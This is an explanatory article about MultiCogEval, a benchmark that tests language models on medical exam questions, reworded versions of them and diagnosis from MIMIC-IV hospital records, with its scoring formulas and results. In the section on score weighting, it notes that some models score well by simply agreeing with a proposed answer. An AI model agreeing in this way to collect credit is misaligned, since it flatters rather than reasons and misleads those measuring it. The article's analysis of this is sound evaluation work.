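# Testing language models on clinical reasoning, from licensing exam questions to hospital admission records

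## What does it mean to test clinical reasoning at several levels?

Clinical reasoning is the process of getting from a patient's complaint to a diagnosis and a treatment. Doctors learn it in stages, starting with facts from textbooks, then cases on paper, then real patients under supervision. Researchers now give similar tasks to language models, programs that can answer questions because they have learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can run a new model on the same tasks and compare results.

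Most medical benchmarks consist of questions from licensing exams, the tests that doctors must pass to practise. Strong models answer most of these questions correctly, but this doesn't show whether they could work out what is wrong with a patient, because exam questions provide every relevant finding and a short list of answers, which a doctor seeing a patient doesn't have. A benchmark with several levels covers both situations. Some tasks only require recalling a fact, some require applying it, and some consist of a whole hospital case. *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MultiCogEval, a benchmark of this kind with three levels.

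### One patient with abdominal pain

In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), Hager, Jungmann and colleagues tested models on the hospital records of people with acute abdominal pain, which accounts for about a tenth of emergency department visits.

The patient has had pain in the upper middle of the abdomen for four days, starting after a heavy dinner. He or she also has chills and a poor appetite, but no earlier illnesses. This is the history, and the skill at this step is information gathering, which means asking the right questions and noticing which answers matter.

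The doctor uses the history to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. Four common candidates are appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) and pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). The site of the pain and the heavy meal point to the pancreas or the gallbladder. The skill at this stage is forming hypotheses. Mistakes here are hard to repair later because doctors don't order examinations for diseases they haven't considered.

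The doctor next orders examinations, which include physical examinations, laboratory tests, cultures, scans and anything else ordered to learn about the patient. Guidelines for all four conditions recommend a physical examination, preferably first. This patient's shows a normal temperature and tenderness in the upper middle and upper right of the abdomen. The gallbladder lies on the upper right, so cholecystitis remains possible. The doctor then orders blood tests. Amylase, an enzyme that the pancreas makes, is 157 units per litre, which is high. The white cell count, which often rises with infection, is normal. This step requires skill in choosing the examination that will best separate the remaining candidates, and in interpreting the result, first against the normal range and then against each hypothesis.

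In the illustration, the doctor now diagnoses pancreatitis without a scan. Another doctor might have wanted an ultrasound of the gallbladder first. Judging whether there is enough evidence is also a skill, and a doctor who stops too early may confidently diagnose the wrong disease.

The last step is planning treatment. Most patients with pancreatitis need supportive care such as fluids and pain relief, but the right plan depends on cause and severity. Of the 538 patients with pancreatitis in the records that Hager and colleagues used, 103 also had the gallbladder removed and 17 had infected tissue drained.

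An exam question about the same patient would give the history, the tenderness and the amylase result in one paragraph, followed by four or five possible answers. The candidate still has to interpret and weigh the findings, but someone else has already chosen the examinations and decided when to stop.

### Two banks of exam questions

Most reported medical scores, including MultiCogEval's, are based on two question banks, MedQA and MedMCQA. The two are superficially similar, and people often cite them together, but their typical questions are quite different.

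Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced the first of these tests, MedQA, in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* They collected freely available online questions from real and mock licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part has 12,723 questions in English, including 1,273 in the test set. Nearly all the American questions are vignettes, short written patient cases made for teaching or testing. One describes a 27-year-old man with three days of pain on urination, unprotected sex on a recent trip, white cells in the urine and a negative urine culture. The candidate has to choose the most likely cause, which is the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis*. Another describes a 57-year-old man with weakness on his right side, a wasted forearm and overactive reflexes in the leg. No disease appears among the options, so the candidate has to recognise amyotrophic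 lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement, and then remember that a mutation in the gene SOD1 can cause it.

MedMCQA is larger and its questions are far shorter. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022) gathered its 193,155 multiple-choice questions, which cover 21 subjects, from two Indian entrance exams, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests for them. Medical graduates take these exams to win places in postgraduate training, not to get a license, although papers often call them licensing exams. The average question has about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 117 in the American part of MedQA. One question asks at which stage of the malaria parasite's life cycle a certain kind of preventive drug acts. Another, reproduced as a sample in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), asks which ultrasound finding is most strongly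 associated with an abnormal number of chromosomes.

MedMCQA's questions can call for reasoning, but rarely about a particular patient. Pal and colleagues would object to calling MedMCQA a test of facts, since they describe most of its questions as "non-factoid" and list more than ten kinds of reasoning in them. *Medmarks* (2026), a recent suite of medical benchmarks, keeps much the same list, from retrieving a fact to comparing options, choosing a treatment and making a diagnosis. A one-line question can take some thought, but 13 tokens leave no room for a history, a physical examination and a set of blood results.

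Early programs scored differently on exams made up mostly of patient cases and exams that mostly tested single facts. Jin and colleagues sorted 100 questions from each part of MedQA. In the American sample, 98 were patient cases, while 75 in the mainland Chinese sample asked for a single piece of knowledge. The best program they tried in 2020 got 36.7% on the American questions, where guessing gives 25%, and 70.1% on the mainland Chinese ones. Their programs searched textbooks for a relevant passage, and the search found nothing useful for 68 of 100 American questions, compared with 4 of 100 mainland Chinese ones. A case about a man with a wasted forearm shares few words with the textbook paragraph needed to answer it. The languages, textbooks and programs also differed, so the gap in scores can't be attributed to question type alone. On MedMCQA, the best program of 2022 reached 47%, while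 the strongest human candidates average about 90%.

### Records from one Boston hospital

To test models at the whole-case level, researchers need records of real patients, and many use MIMIC-IV, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology prepare it together. It covers adults who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit. The current version, released in October 2024, runs from 2008 to 2022 and includes 364,627 patients and 546,028 hospital stays (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*).

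An admission record is what the hospital stored for one stay, including laboratory values, cultures and the organisms that grew in them, doctors' orders, medicines, moves between wards and billing codes. A companion dataset, *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains the written notes. It has 331,794 discharge summaries, the long narratives that explain why a patient came in and what happened next, and about 2.3 million radiology reports. To protect patients, the team replaced their identifying numbers with random ones, and names and similar details in the notes with three underscores. They also shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200, which preserves intervals such as the time between two blood tests.

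These records were not created as tests. The database contains implausible values because the team deliberately left the data uncleaned. It also includes results only for the examinations that staff ordered, so a model that requests a different scan gets no result.

Most benchmarks built on hospital records take the discharge diagnosis, recorded when the patient leaves hospital, as the right answer. In MIMIC-IV's coded tables, the diagnoses come from trained coders, who read the signed notes and assign up to 39 billing codes per stay. The codes have an order, but Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, warn that the billing department has little reason to make that order a perfect ranking of importance. A benchmark that needs one main diagnosis per patient has to find it some other way or accept some noise in its answer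 key.

PhysioNet, the MIT-run repository that distributes MIMIC-IV, requires users to complete training in research on human subjects and sign an agreement. Under its licence, the user "will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else". Sending a record to a company's model over the internet counts as sharing. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (April 2023) applied this rule to OpenAI's programming interface and ChatGPT, and pointed researchers to a few services with stricter data handling, including Microsoft's Azure with human review turned off. Hager and colleagues read the terms as ruling out GPT-4 and Google's Med-PaLM. They tested only models that they could download and run themselves, all based on Meta's Llama 2, so their results on real records did not include the strongest models of the day.

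The current rule dates from 24 September 2025, and PhysioNet had posted no later notice on language models as of 21 November 2026. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) keeps the ban on sharing the data and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. Researchers may use a cloud service only if they have verified that it retains no data, trains no model on the data and lets no human review it. PhysioNet no longer recommends any company by name. Separately, in July 2025 PhysioNet began to block users in China, Russia and four other countries from "certain" controlled datasets to comply with a US Justice Department programme. The announcement does not name the datasets. If MIMIC-IV is one of them, Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work in Beijing, would struggle to repeat their own test.

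### Bloom's taxonomy

In 1956 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and colleagues published a classification of learning objectives with six levels of thinking: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. In 2001 Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl revised it, changing the nouns to verbs and swapping the top two levels, so that making something new now ranks above judging it. The patient with pancreatitis can illustrate each revised level.

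| Revised level | What the learner does | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Recalls a fact | Name an enzyme that rises in the blood in pancreatitis |
| Understand | Explains an idea | Explain how a gallstone can inflame the pancreas |
| Apply | Uses knowledge in a new situation | Use a severity score on a new patient's results |
| Analyse | Breaks information into parts and relates them | Sort this patient's findings into those that favour pancreatitis and those that favour cholecystitis |
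| Evaluate | Judges and justifies a decision | Decide whether the evidence supports a diagnosis now or calls for a scan first |
| Create | Puts the parts together into something new | Write a plan of examinations and treatment for this patient |

Medical educators often group the six levels into three. According to *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, a paper on written assessment in clinical medicine, they conventionally call the first two levels low, the third intermediate and the last three high. They agree less about which levels a multiple-choice question can test. One view in the same paper is that a good vignette tests the higher levels well, because the candidate must analyse and interpret raw findings. In *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, a study of a medical school test, the researchers expected most single-best-answer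 questions to test only the first three levels.

A study of real exam questions favours the first view. *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties* classified 119 questions from a progress test for medical students, 44% as high-level and 29% as low-level. Most questions in internal medicine, surgery and paediatrics were rated high, while most in the basic sciences were rated low. These ratings rest on human judgement, but they suggest that a question's level depends more on its content than on its format. By that reasoning, a MedQA vignette belongs at a higher level than a one-line MedMCQA item. Zhou and colleagues place both at their lowest level, which many medical teachers would dispute.

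Bloom and his successors described how people learn, so their levels may not suit language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and may not find the levels difficult in the same order. Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *LLMs meet Bloom's Taxonomy*, mapped widely used general benchmarks onto the six levels and found that models do generally perform better at the lower ones. They also found large gaps in the skills the benchmarks cover, so there is less evidence about the higher levels.

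### From exam scores to levels

Exam scores rose very quickly after 2020. By 2023 GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had reached 90.2% on MedQA. That score depended on an elaborate prompt (the text a user gives the model) that led it to reason step by step. A simpler and very common aid is to include a few solved questions in the prompt to show the model what a good answer looks like. Scores with and without such help are not directly comparable, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers prompted the model.

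With exam scores that high, researchers turned to what the exams leave out. Hager and colleagues gave models only the patient's history and made them request any other information. They reported in 2024 that the models' diagnoses were well below the standard of doctors. Two of the five models in the study, both specialised in medicine, couldn't do this task because they were not instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning is extra training in following instructions, so that a model can take on new tasks. Without it, a model may continue a text fluently but be unable to carry out a request.

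Earlier groups had each tested one end of the range. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues combined the two kinds of test. Their low level is exam questions, the middle level is reworked versions of the same questions, and the high level is diagnosis from MIMIC-IV records. They match these levels to medical school, clinical internship and residency, the years of supervised hospital work after graduation. The models saw five worked examples before each question at the low and middle levels and none in the hospital task. For the exam-based levels, the team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next word, to 0, so that it always chose the most likely one. They repeated these runs with different worked examples to see how much the scores changed.

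## How is a three-level benchmark built from exam questions and hospital records?

MultiCogEval scores a model separately at each of its three levels and doesn't combine the scores. This should show where a model starts to fail, but a score can also drop from one level to the next for reasons other than harder thinking, such as a change of topic or a stricter scoring rule. Zhou and colleagues therefore set three requirements for any test with several levels. Task relevance means that the tasks at each level require the kind of thinking that level represents. Knowledge consistency means that all levels cover the same medical knowledge, as far as possible. Metric alignment means that all scores use the same scale.

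The five-level framework in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) uses different measures for different levels instead of a common scale. It measures precision in naming and classifying at the bottom, logical consistency and coverage of the differential diagnosis in the middle, and the safety of treatment plans and the coherence of long dialogues at the top. These measures probably fit their tasks better than a common scale would, but subtracting a score at one level from a score at another makes no sense.

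### An earlier benchmark from the same group

Much of MultiCogEval's design comes from *MultifacetEval* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that four of the same researchers published a year earlier. *MultifacetEval* grew out of an inconsistency in GPT-3.5-turbo, then a widely used OpenAI model. The model picked the right symptom in a multiple-choice question from the American medical licensing exam, then marked as false a statement containing the same answer.

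The team suspected that exam scores overstated the models' ability, since some models might have had extra training on multiple-choice questions. They took 800 questions from MedQA's American test set and asked each in four forms, as the original question, a true-or-false statement, a proposed answer to check and correct, and a question with several right options. A model was credited with mastering a piece of knowledge only if it got all four right. GPT-3.5-turbo scored about 50% lower by this measure than on the multiple-choice questions alone. Part of the drop occurs because a model that sometimes makes mistakes will get four questions right less often than one.

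MultiCogEval keeps the true-or-false statements and the proposed answers, but uses a new format instead of the questions with several right options. It scores each format separately, so a model no longer has to get every format right to earn credit.

### The enzyme question

The low level consists of ordinary exam questions, with five options for those from MedQA and four for those from MedMCQA. The MedMCQA questions come from the part of the question bank meant for developing models, because the answers to its test questions are not public.

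In one MedQA question, a 25-year-old man has had worsening pain in his left shoulder for three years, with no injury, fever or morning stiffness. The candidate must say which of five enzymes he most likely lacks. The answer is homogentisic acid oxidase. People without a working version of this enzyme have alkaptonuria, a rare inherited disease in which homogentisic acid, a by-product of breaking down the amino acid tyrosine, builds up. The acid darkens the urine and damages cartilage, which explains joint pain in such a young man.

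The wrong options belong to other inherited diseases. Medbullets, an exam preparation website, links a lack of phenylalanine hydroxylase to phenylketonuria and a lack of the branched-chain enzyme to maple syrup urine disease. So the candidate has to recognise the disease from the case and then remember which enzyme goes with it.

*Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (2026) sorts such questions differently. It counts MedQA questions from Step 1 of the three-step American licensing exam as knowledge recall and those from Steps 2 and 3 as clinical reasoning, and it splits MedMCQA in a similar way. This sorting can be awkward for questions like the enzyme one, which begins with a patient case but ends by asking about biochemistry. MultiCogEval avoids the problem by sorting questions by format alone.

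For the middle level, Zhou and colleagues reworked each question into three further formats. The case stays the same in all of them.

| Format | What the model gets after the case | Right answer | Chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (low level) | Five enzymes | Homogentisic acid oxidase | 1 in 5 |
| Statement validation | The statement that this patient most likely lacks homogentisic acid oxidase | Correct | 1 in 2 |
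| Two-step rectification | Five enzymes, and the information that "Alice" chose phenylalanine hydroxylase | Incorrect, it is homogentisic acid oxidase | 1 in 5, after a weighting explained below |
| Answer existence | Five enzymes, with tyrosine aminotransferase in place of homogentisic acid oxidase, and the question whether the right answer is among them | No | 1 in 2 |

The benchmark places judging one statement at a higher level than choosing among five enzymes, although it looks easier. The argument is that a list of options provides clues. A candidate who has never heard of homogentisic acid oxidase may still choose it by eliminating the other four, but a single statement comes with no alternatives to compare.

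The argument for two-step rectification is that medical decisions build on earlier ones. A doctor chooses a treatment based on the diagnosis, so it matters whether a model can check one step before taking the next.

Answer existence is meant to imitate the huge number of diseases a doctor has to consider. The model is told there is a 50% chance that the right answer is missing, so it can't just pick the most plausible option. Tyrosine aminotransferase is a good decoy because it acts two steps before the missing enzyme in the same chain of reactions, and a model that only associates the case with tyrosine could easily choose it. Still, deciding whether the right answer is among five enzymes is very different from searching through hundreds of diseases.

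Each format comes in a pair with opposite answers, so that a model can't score well by always replying the same thing. One statement names the right enzyme and the other a wrong one. Alice is right in one version and wrong in the other. The options contain the answer in one version and lack it in the other. That makes six middle-level questions for every exam question. The 795 questions from MedQA become 4,770, and the 2,816 from MedMCQA become 16,896. (The appendix gives 800 for MedQA, but 4,770 is six times 795.)

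Anyone who can name the missing enzyme without help can answer all six versions. The low and middle levels rest on exactly the same medical knowledge, which is the strength of the design but also a reason to doubt the label "application". The patient, the disease and the fact to remember stay the same, and the versions differ only in how much the wording gives away. *MultifacetEval* also suggested that models might score lower on reworded questions because they have probably seen far more multiple-choice questions than other kinds during training. A lower score at the middle level could therefore reflect a shallow grasp of the medicine or just less familiarity with the format, and the score alone can't show which.

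### GPT-4o as question writer

The rectification questions needed only a template and the original options. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to write the statements and the decoys. For each statement, they gave it the question, the options, the right answer, the option to include and two solved examples. One example turns a question about the gene for the mineralisation of dentin, the hard tissue under tooth enamel, into a sentence that names a wrong gene and is labelled "False". They found that the statements were more accurate when GPT-4o had the right answer as well as the option to include. For each decoy, they gave GPT-4o the question and the right answer and asked for a misleading but incorrect option.

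Three doctors with more than three years of experience then checked a sample of 100 from the benchmark's roughly 7,200 statements and 3,600 decoys, and judged about 95% of them sound. If exactly 95 were sound, the true share across the benchmark could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%.

Bad items probably do the most harm in the answer existence format. If GPT-4o's decoy is a defensible answer, a model that knows the subject well will reply "yes" and be marked wrong. The team also tested GPT-4o on the decoys it had written, and nobody has measured whether that helped it.

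### From disease names to 2,176 admissions

Rewording an exam question can't turn it into a hospital stay, so to keep the knowledge consistent at the high level, the team looked for real patients with the diseases that the questions mention. They ran MedCAT, a program that recognises medical terms in text, over the questions to build a pool of diseases, then searched MIMIC-IV's diagnosis codes for admissions with those diseases.

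Since the codes don't reliably show which diagnosis was the main one, the team kept a record only if the discharge diagnosis in the doctors' notes listed a disease from the pool first. They also removed records with several diseases, to leave one right answer per patient, but the paper describes this rule in two ways. In the main text, the rule excludes records with more than two diseases in the discharge diagnosis. In the appendix, it excludes records with more than one disease from the pool. A stricter rule makes the remaining patients less like the many who arrive in hospital with several conditions at once.

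The team then evened out the number of admissions per disease by dropping diseases with ten or fewer and drawing 100 at random from those with more than 100. This left 2,176 admissions covering 42 diseases in eight body systems, an average of about 52 per disease.

Every disease at the high level appears somewhere in the exam questions, but many questions have no counterpart among the patients. Alkaptonuria, for example, affects roughly one person in 200,000, so one would expect about two cases among all the patients in MIMIC-IV, far too few to pass the threshold of more than ten admissions. The enzyme question therefore almost certainly has no counterpart at the high level. Where a disease appears in both the questions and the hospital records, the questions may be about its enzymes, drugs or complications, while the hospital task is only to name it.

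Hospital records also give away answers in a way that exam questions don't, and a benchmark has to remove the hints. Hager and colleagues went to some trouble over this when they prepared their own 2,400 admissions for abdominal pain:

- They removed patients whose history already named the disease, most of whom had come from elsewhere with a diagnosis.
- They kept only the "findings" section of each radiology report, because the conclusions often contain the radiologist's diagnosis.
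- They replaced any remaining mention of the main diagnosis with three underscores.
- If the hospital had repeated a laboratory test, they kept the first result, so that the model would see the patient before treatment.
- They added laboratory results and scans from the day before admission, since many useful emergency results carry no admission number.

Zhou and colleagues do not describe such precautions in their paper. In their code repository, THUMLP's *MultiCogEval*, they say only that they adapted the data creation process of Hager's dataset. They probably kept most of the precautions on the list, but may have left some out. A single unmasked diagnosis in a patient's history would let a model copy the answer to a hard case instead of reasoning through it.

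The repository includes the script that builds the high-level cases from MIMIC-IV, so researchers with access to the database can check them. The database's licence prevents the repository from including the cases themselves, so anyone who wants to use the high level has to rebuild them. The exam-based questions come ready to use.

### How a model works through an admission

If the record of the patient with four days of upper abdominal pain were part of the benchmark, the model would first receive the history and a menu of five actions: physical examination, laboratory tests, microbiology tests, imaging and final diagnosis. It would have to write a short rationale before choosing one.

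If the model chooses the physical examination, it gets that whole section of the notes. If it chooses laboratory tests, it gets a further prompt to name them. It might list amylase, lipase and a white cell count, and a program then returns those values from the record. Microbiology and imaging work the same way. When the model chooses the final diagnosis, it must name a specific disease, and the case ends.

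After each step, the menu contains only the remaining actions. Read literally, this means a model must order all its laboratory tests at once and can't order another after seeing a scan, though doctors often do. Hager and colleagues did let a model request the same kind of scan again, and each request returned the next report in chronological order until none were left.

The program also has to recognize which examination the model is requesting, since the same test can have several names. The team linked the examination names in MIMIC-IV to the Unified Medical Language System, a large thesaurus of medical terms, and counted a request as a match if its wording was at least 90% similar to a known synonym. They built a table by hand for names that this method missed. Three doctors checked 100 samples and found that the program had recognized about 95% of the examinations the models requested.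 When the program misses a request, the model doesn't receive the result and its score for ordering falls.

Panels could be a bigger problem. Doctors usually order a complete blood count rather than ordering haemoglobin, white cell count and platelet count separately. Hager and colleagues linked the names of common panels to all the tests inside them. Zhou and colleagues do not say whether their table does the same. If it doesn't, a model that orders panels will appear to have ordered very few tests.

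A model that picks an unavailable action or ignores the required format gets a warning and another try. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in, it has to summarise the conversation and continue from the summary. The team set the temperature to 0.8 for this task, instead of the 0 used for the exam-based levels, because they thought a low setting might make models too conservative. They ran the whole task three times.

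### Correcting for lucky guesses

Guessing gets one question in five right when there are five options and one in two when there are only two, so raw percentages from different formats are not on the same scale. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest, with a chance r of being right each time. Its accuracy will be k + (1 − k) × r. Solving this for k gives the formula that Zhou and colleagues use:

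chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − r) / (1 − r)

Adjusting for guessing turns a raw accuracy of 80% into (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 75%, when questions have five options, and into (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 60%, when they have two. Blind guessing scores 0, a perfect paper scores 100%, and a model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

The formula assumes blind guessing, which is its weak point. Someone who knows about phenylketonuria and maple syrup urine disease can rule out two of the five enzymes and then has a one in three chance of guessing correctly. The formula counts part of this advantage as knowledge, and perhaps it should, but a model can gain more of this credit from formats that offer more clues.

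The correction also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. If the key were wrong for 5% of the yes-or-no questions, a flawless model would have an accuracy of 95% before the correction and 90% after it.

For the hospital task, the team set r to zero because a model that has to name a disease without a list to choose from will almost never guess the right one. This leaves the score unchanged.

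Scores for two-step rectification also need to be weighted. *MultifacetEval* had shown that some models do well on such questions simply by agreeing with whatever answer they are given, which is right half the time. Counting both halves equally would reward this, so questions in which Alice is right get a weight a and those in which she is wrong get a weight 1 − a, with a chosen so that no guessing strategy beats another.

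Let N be the number of options, and let a guesser agree with Alice with probability p. When Alice is right, the guesser scores with probability p. When she is wrong, the guesser has to disagree, which happens with probability 1 − p, and then pick the right answer from the N − 1 other options. The expected score is

a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p) / (N − 1)

For the result not to depend on p, the two terms that contain p must cancel, so a must equal (1 − a) / (N − 1). Multiplying out gives a × N = 1, so a = 1/N. Putting this back into the expression gives p/N + (1 − p)/N, which is 1/N for any p.

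With five options, the questions in which Alice is right count for 20% of the score and those in which she is wrong for 80%, the same proportions as if she had picked her answer at random. A model that always agrees with her gets 50% without the weighting and 20% with it. A model that always disagrees and guesses among the other four options gets 12.5% without it and 20% with it. After the weighting, the usual correction applies with r = 1/N, and a model's middle-level score is the average over the three formats.

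### Full-path accuracy

A model at the high level can fail by naming the wrong disease or by naming the right one without having ordered the examinations that would justify it. End-point accuracy, the share of cases with the right final diagnosis, only detects the first kind of failure. Zhou and colleagues wanted a score that detects both, so they multiply two numbers for each record and average the products:

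full-path accuracy = average of (1 if the diagnosis is right, otherwise 0) × (examination recall)

Examination recall is the fraction of examinations in the record that the model also ordered. If a record has 20 examinations and a model orders 8 of them and names the right disease, it scores 1 × 8/20 = 0.4. If it orders all 20 but names the wrong disease, it scores 0. Ordering examinations that aren't in the record doesn't affect the score.

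Multiplying end-point accuracy by examination recall makes the score harder to interpret. An average of 0.4 could come from a model that orders every examination and gets 40% of the diagnoses right, or from one that gets every diagnosis right but orders only 40% of the examinations. A hospital would have different concerns about each. The team also reports the two measures separately for the best model of each family.

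The paper adds that both parts are macro-averages, which are computed within each group and then averaged across groups, so that small groups count as much as large ones. For examination recall, the groups are the types of examination. Without this step, laboratory tests would dominate the score because a hospital stay produces so many of them. Suppose the 20 examinations in the invented record are 16 laboratory tests, 2 cultures and 2 scans, and the model ordered 6 laboratory tests, no cultures and both scans. Its recall by type is 0.375, 0 and 1, which averages to 0.46 instead of 0.4. If all 8 orders had been laboratory tests, the average would be only 0.17. This example assumes that the averaging takes place within each record, which the paper doesn't specify.

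For diagnoses, the groups are the 42 diseases. If a model averages 0.6 over 100 patients with a common disease and 0.1 over 12 patients with a rarer one, the macro-average is 0.35, whereas pooling all 112 patients would give about 0.55. So a model can't do well just by being good at the most common conditions. But the score for a disease with a dozen records depends heavily on a few patients.

### "Only when necessary"

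In the prompt for the hospital task, Zhou and colleagues tell the model to order examinations "only when necessary for diagnosis", for efficiency, and to give its diagnosis as soon as it is confident. They then score it on how much of the record it ordered, so a model loses marks for following the instruction and isn't penalized for ordering everything it can think of.

The mismatch matters because hospitals also order tests that a diagnosis doesn't require. *Inappropriate laboratory testing in internal medicine inpatients* (Vrijsen, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2020) covers 3,938 admissions to a ward in Utrecht. Patients had an average of 5.7 rounds of laboratory tests in their first week, while Dutch advice is no more than two. Doctors repeated more than 80% of sodium and potassium tests that had come back normal. Most orders for lipase also included amylase, although American pathologists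 recommend lipase alone when a doctor suspects pancreatitis. If doctors had ordered both, a model that followed this recommendation would get half the credit for the pair.

Repeated tests may not matter much for MultiCogEval, because if it follows Hager's preparation, each test appears once per record, however often the hospital ran it. But initial tests are unnecessary more often than repeats. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi, Ding and colleagues, 2013) combined 42 studies covering 1.6 million orders and found that 20.6% of tests were unnecessary overall, with 43.9% for initial tests and 7.4% for repeats. If 9 of the 20 examinations in the invented record were unnecessary, a model that ordered exactly the 11 useful ones and got the diagnosis right would score 0.55. The study's figures come from laboratory tests in many hospitals and vary widely with the criteria used,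 so they only indicate how large the effect could be in Boston.

Zhou and colleagues count only what a model leaves out because, they argue, missing a critical examination can do far more harm than ordering one the patient didn't need. Good evidence supports them. Zhi and colleagues found that doctors failed to order 44.8% of the tests that patients should have had, though this estimate rests on only eight studies. *Laboratory Demand Management Strategies*, a review of ways to curb unneeded tests, cites two analyses of malpractice claims over missed or delayed diagnoses, in which failure to order the right test played a part in 55% of outpatient cases and 58% of emergency department cases. Unneeded tests do harm too, mainly through false alarms that lead to further procedures, but a missed diagnosis is usually worse.

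The argument justifies measuring recall, but not the list of examinations that recall is measured against. The argument is about critical examinations, but the formula gives equal weight to every examination of the same type, so a routine sodium test counts as much as the lipase test that would settle the diagnosis. A model also gets no credit for suggesting a useful test that the Boston doctors overlooked. A list drawn from clinical guidelines would avoid both problems, and Hager and colleagues checked their models' laboratory orders against one.

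The prompt is easier to fix. The argument about missed tests doesn't require telling the model to be sparing, and a run without the words "only when necessary" would show how much of the missing recall comes from models following that instruction.

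## What did models score at each level?

Zhou and colleagues tested 40 language models on MultiCogEval, 32 general ones and 8 with extra training on medical text. The oldest are the first Llama models, which Meta released in early 2023. The newest are OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1, both from January 2025. Newer models have since surpassed all of them.

The table gives chance-corrected scores out of 100 for six of the models. The low and middle scores are averages over MedQA and MedMCQA, and the high score is full-path accuracy on the hospital records.

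| Model | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9 | 65.5 | 26.5 |
| o3-mini | 81.3 | 64.5 | 15.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1 | 42.4 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 49.3 | 19.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 62.3 | 39.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0 | 37.7 | 13.8 |

These scores look low next to the exam scores that companies usually report, partly because they are corrected for guessing. GPT-4o's corrected score of 78.3 on MedQA alone means it answered about 83% of the questions correctly. The models were also tested without the elaborate prompt that GPT-4 was given when it scored 90.2%.

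Small differences in the table mean little. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were expensive to run, so the team tested them on only about a tenth of the benchmark. A tenth of the MedQA questions is about 80, few enough that chance can easily move a score by five points. A tenth of the hospital records would be about 218, or five patients per disease. With samples this small, the two models are effectively tied at the high level.

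### The fall from level to level

All six models did worse at each step up. GPT-4o's score fell 22 points from the low level to the middle and another 30 from the middle to the high. DeepSeek-V3's fell 30 and then 23. Nearly all the other models show the same pattern, though a few of the weakest do not. Google's tiny Gemma2-2B, for example, scored 19.5 at the low level, 2.8 at the middle and 5.0 at the high, but its middle score was so close to zero that it could hardly fall further.

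The middle-level score is an average over three formats that turned out to be very unequal in difficulty.

| Model | Multiple choice (low level) | Two-step rectification | Statement validation | Answer existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 66.3 | 58.8 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.1 | 67.4 | 53.7 | 6.3 |
| Llama3-70B | 62.3 | 60.0 | 47.2 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 69.7 | 45.3 |

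Models scored at most five points lower when checking and correcting Alice's answer than on ordinary multiple choice, and between 12 and 18 points lower when judging a single statement. The hardest task by far was saying whether the right answer was among the options. DeepSeek-V3's score of 6.3 means it got about 53% of these yes-or-no questions right, when always answering "yes" would have scored 50%.

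This one format accounts for about three quarters of the fall from the low to the middle level for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-70B. Without it, GPT-4o would have dropped by about 9 points instead of 22. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the larger set of possible answers. A simpler explanation seems at least as likely: a model that must answer immediately may just look for the best option on the list and, having found a plausible one, answer that it is there. R1, which did far better, has time to work out the missing enzyme before looking for it.

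Strong and weak models also differed in which of the two question banks they scored higher on. GPT-4o scored 78.3 on MedQA's patient cases and 64.0 on MedMCQA's one-line questions. The weakest models showed the reverse pattern, with the smallest original Llama scoring 3.4 on MedQA and 10.4 on MedMCQA. The strong models therefore did better on the questions that look more like clinical work, which complicates treating the low level as a single step in difficulty.

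### Bigger models

A model's size is usually given as its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama3 scored 38.2 at the low level, 11.4 at the middle level and 10.5 at the high level, while the 70-billion version scored 62.3, 39.0 and 17.8. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the 7-billion version scored 44.1, 25.9 and 9.5, and the 72-billion version scored 64.8, 45.0 and 16.1.

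Zhou and colleagues conclude that model size matters more at higher levels, but that depends on how the gap is measured. They compare ratios, and the larger Llama3 scores 1.6 times as high as the smaller one at the low level, 3.4 times at the middle level and 1.7 times at the high level. Measured in points, the gap is smallest at the high level, about 7 points for both families, because both the larger and smaller models score low there. The claim holds up best for the middle level, and more clearly for Llama3 than for Qwen2.5.

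Larger models also didn't always score higher. Llama3-8B scored twice as high on the hospital task as Llama2-70B (10.5 against 5.2), although it has about a ninth of the parameters. Meta trained Llama3-8B on 15 trillion tokens of text and Llama2-70B on 2 trillion. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi3 model did worse on the hospital records than the 7-billion-parameter version.

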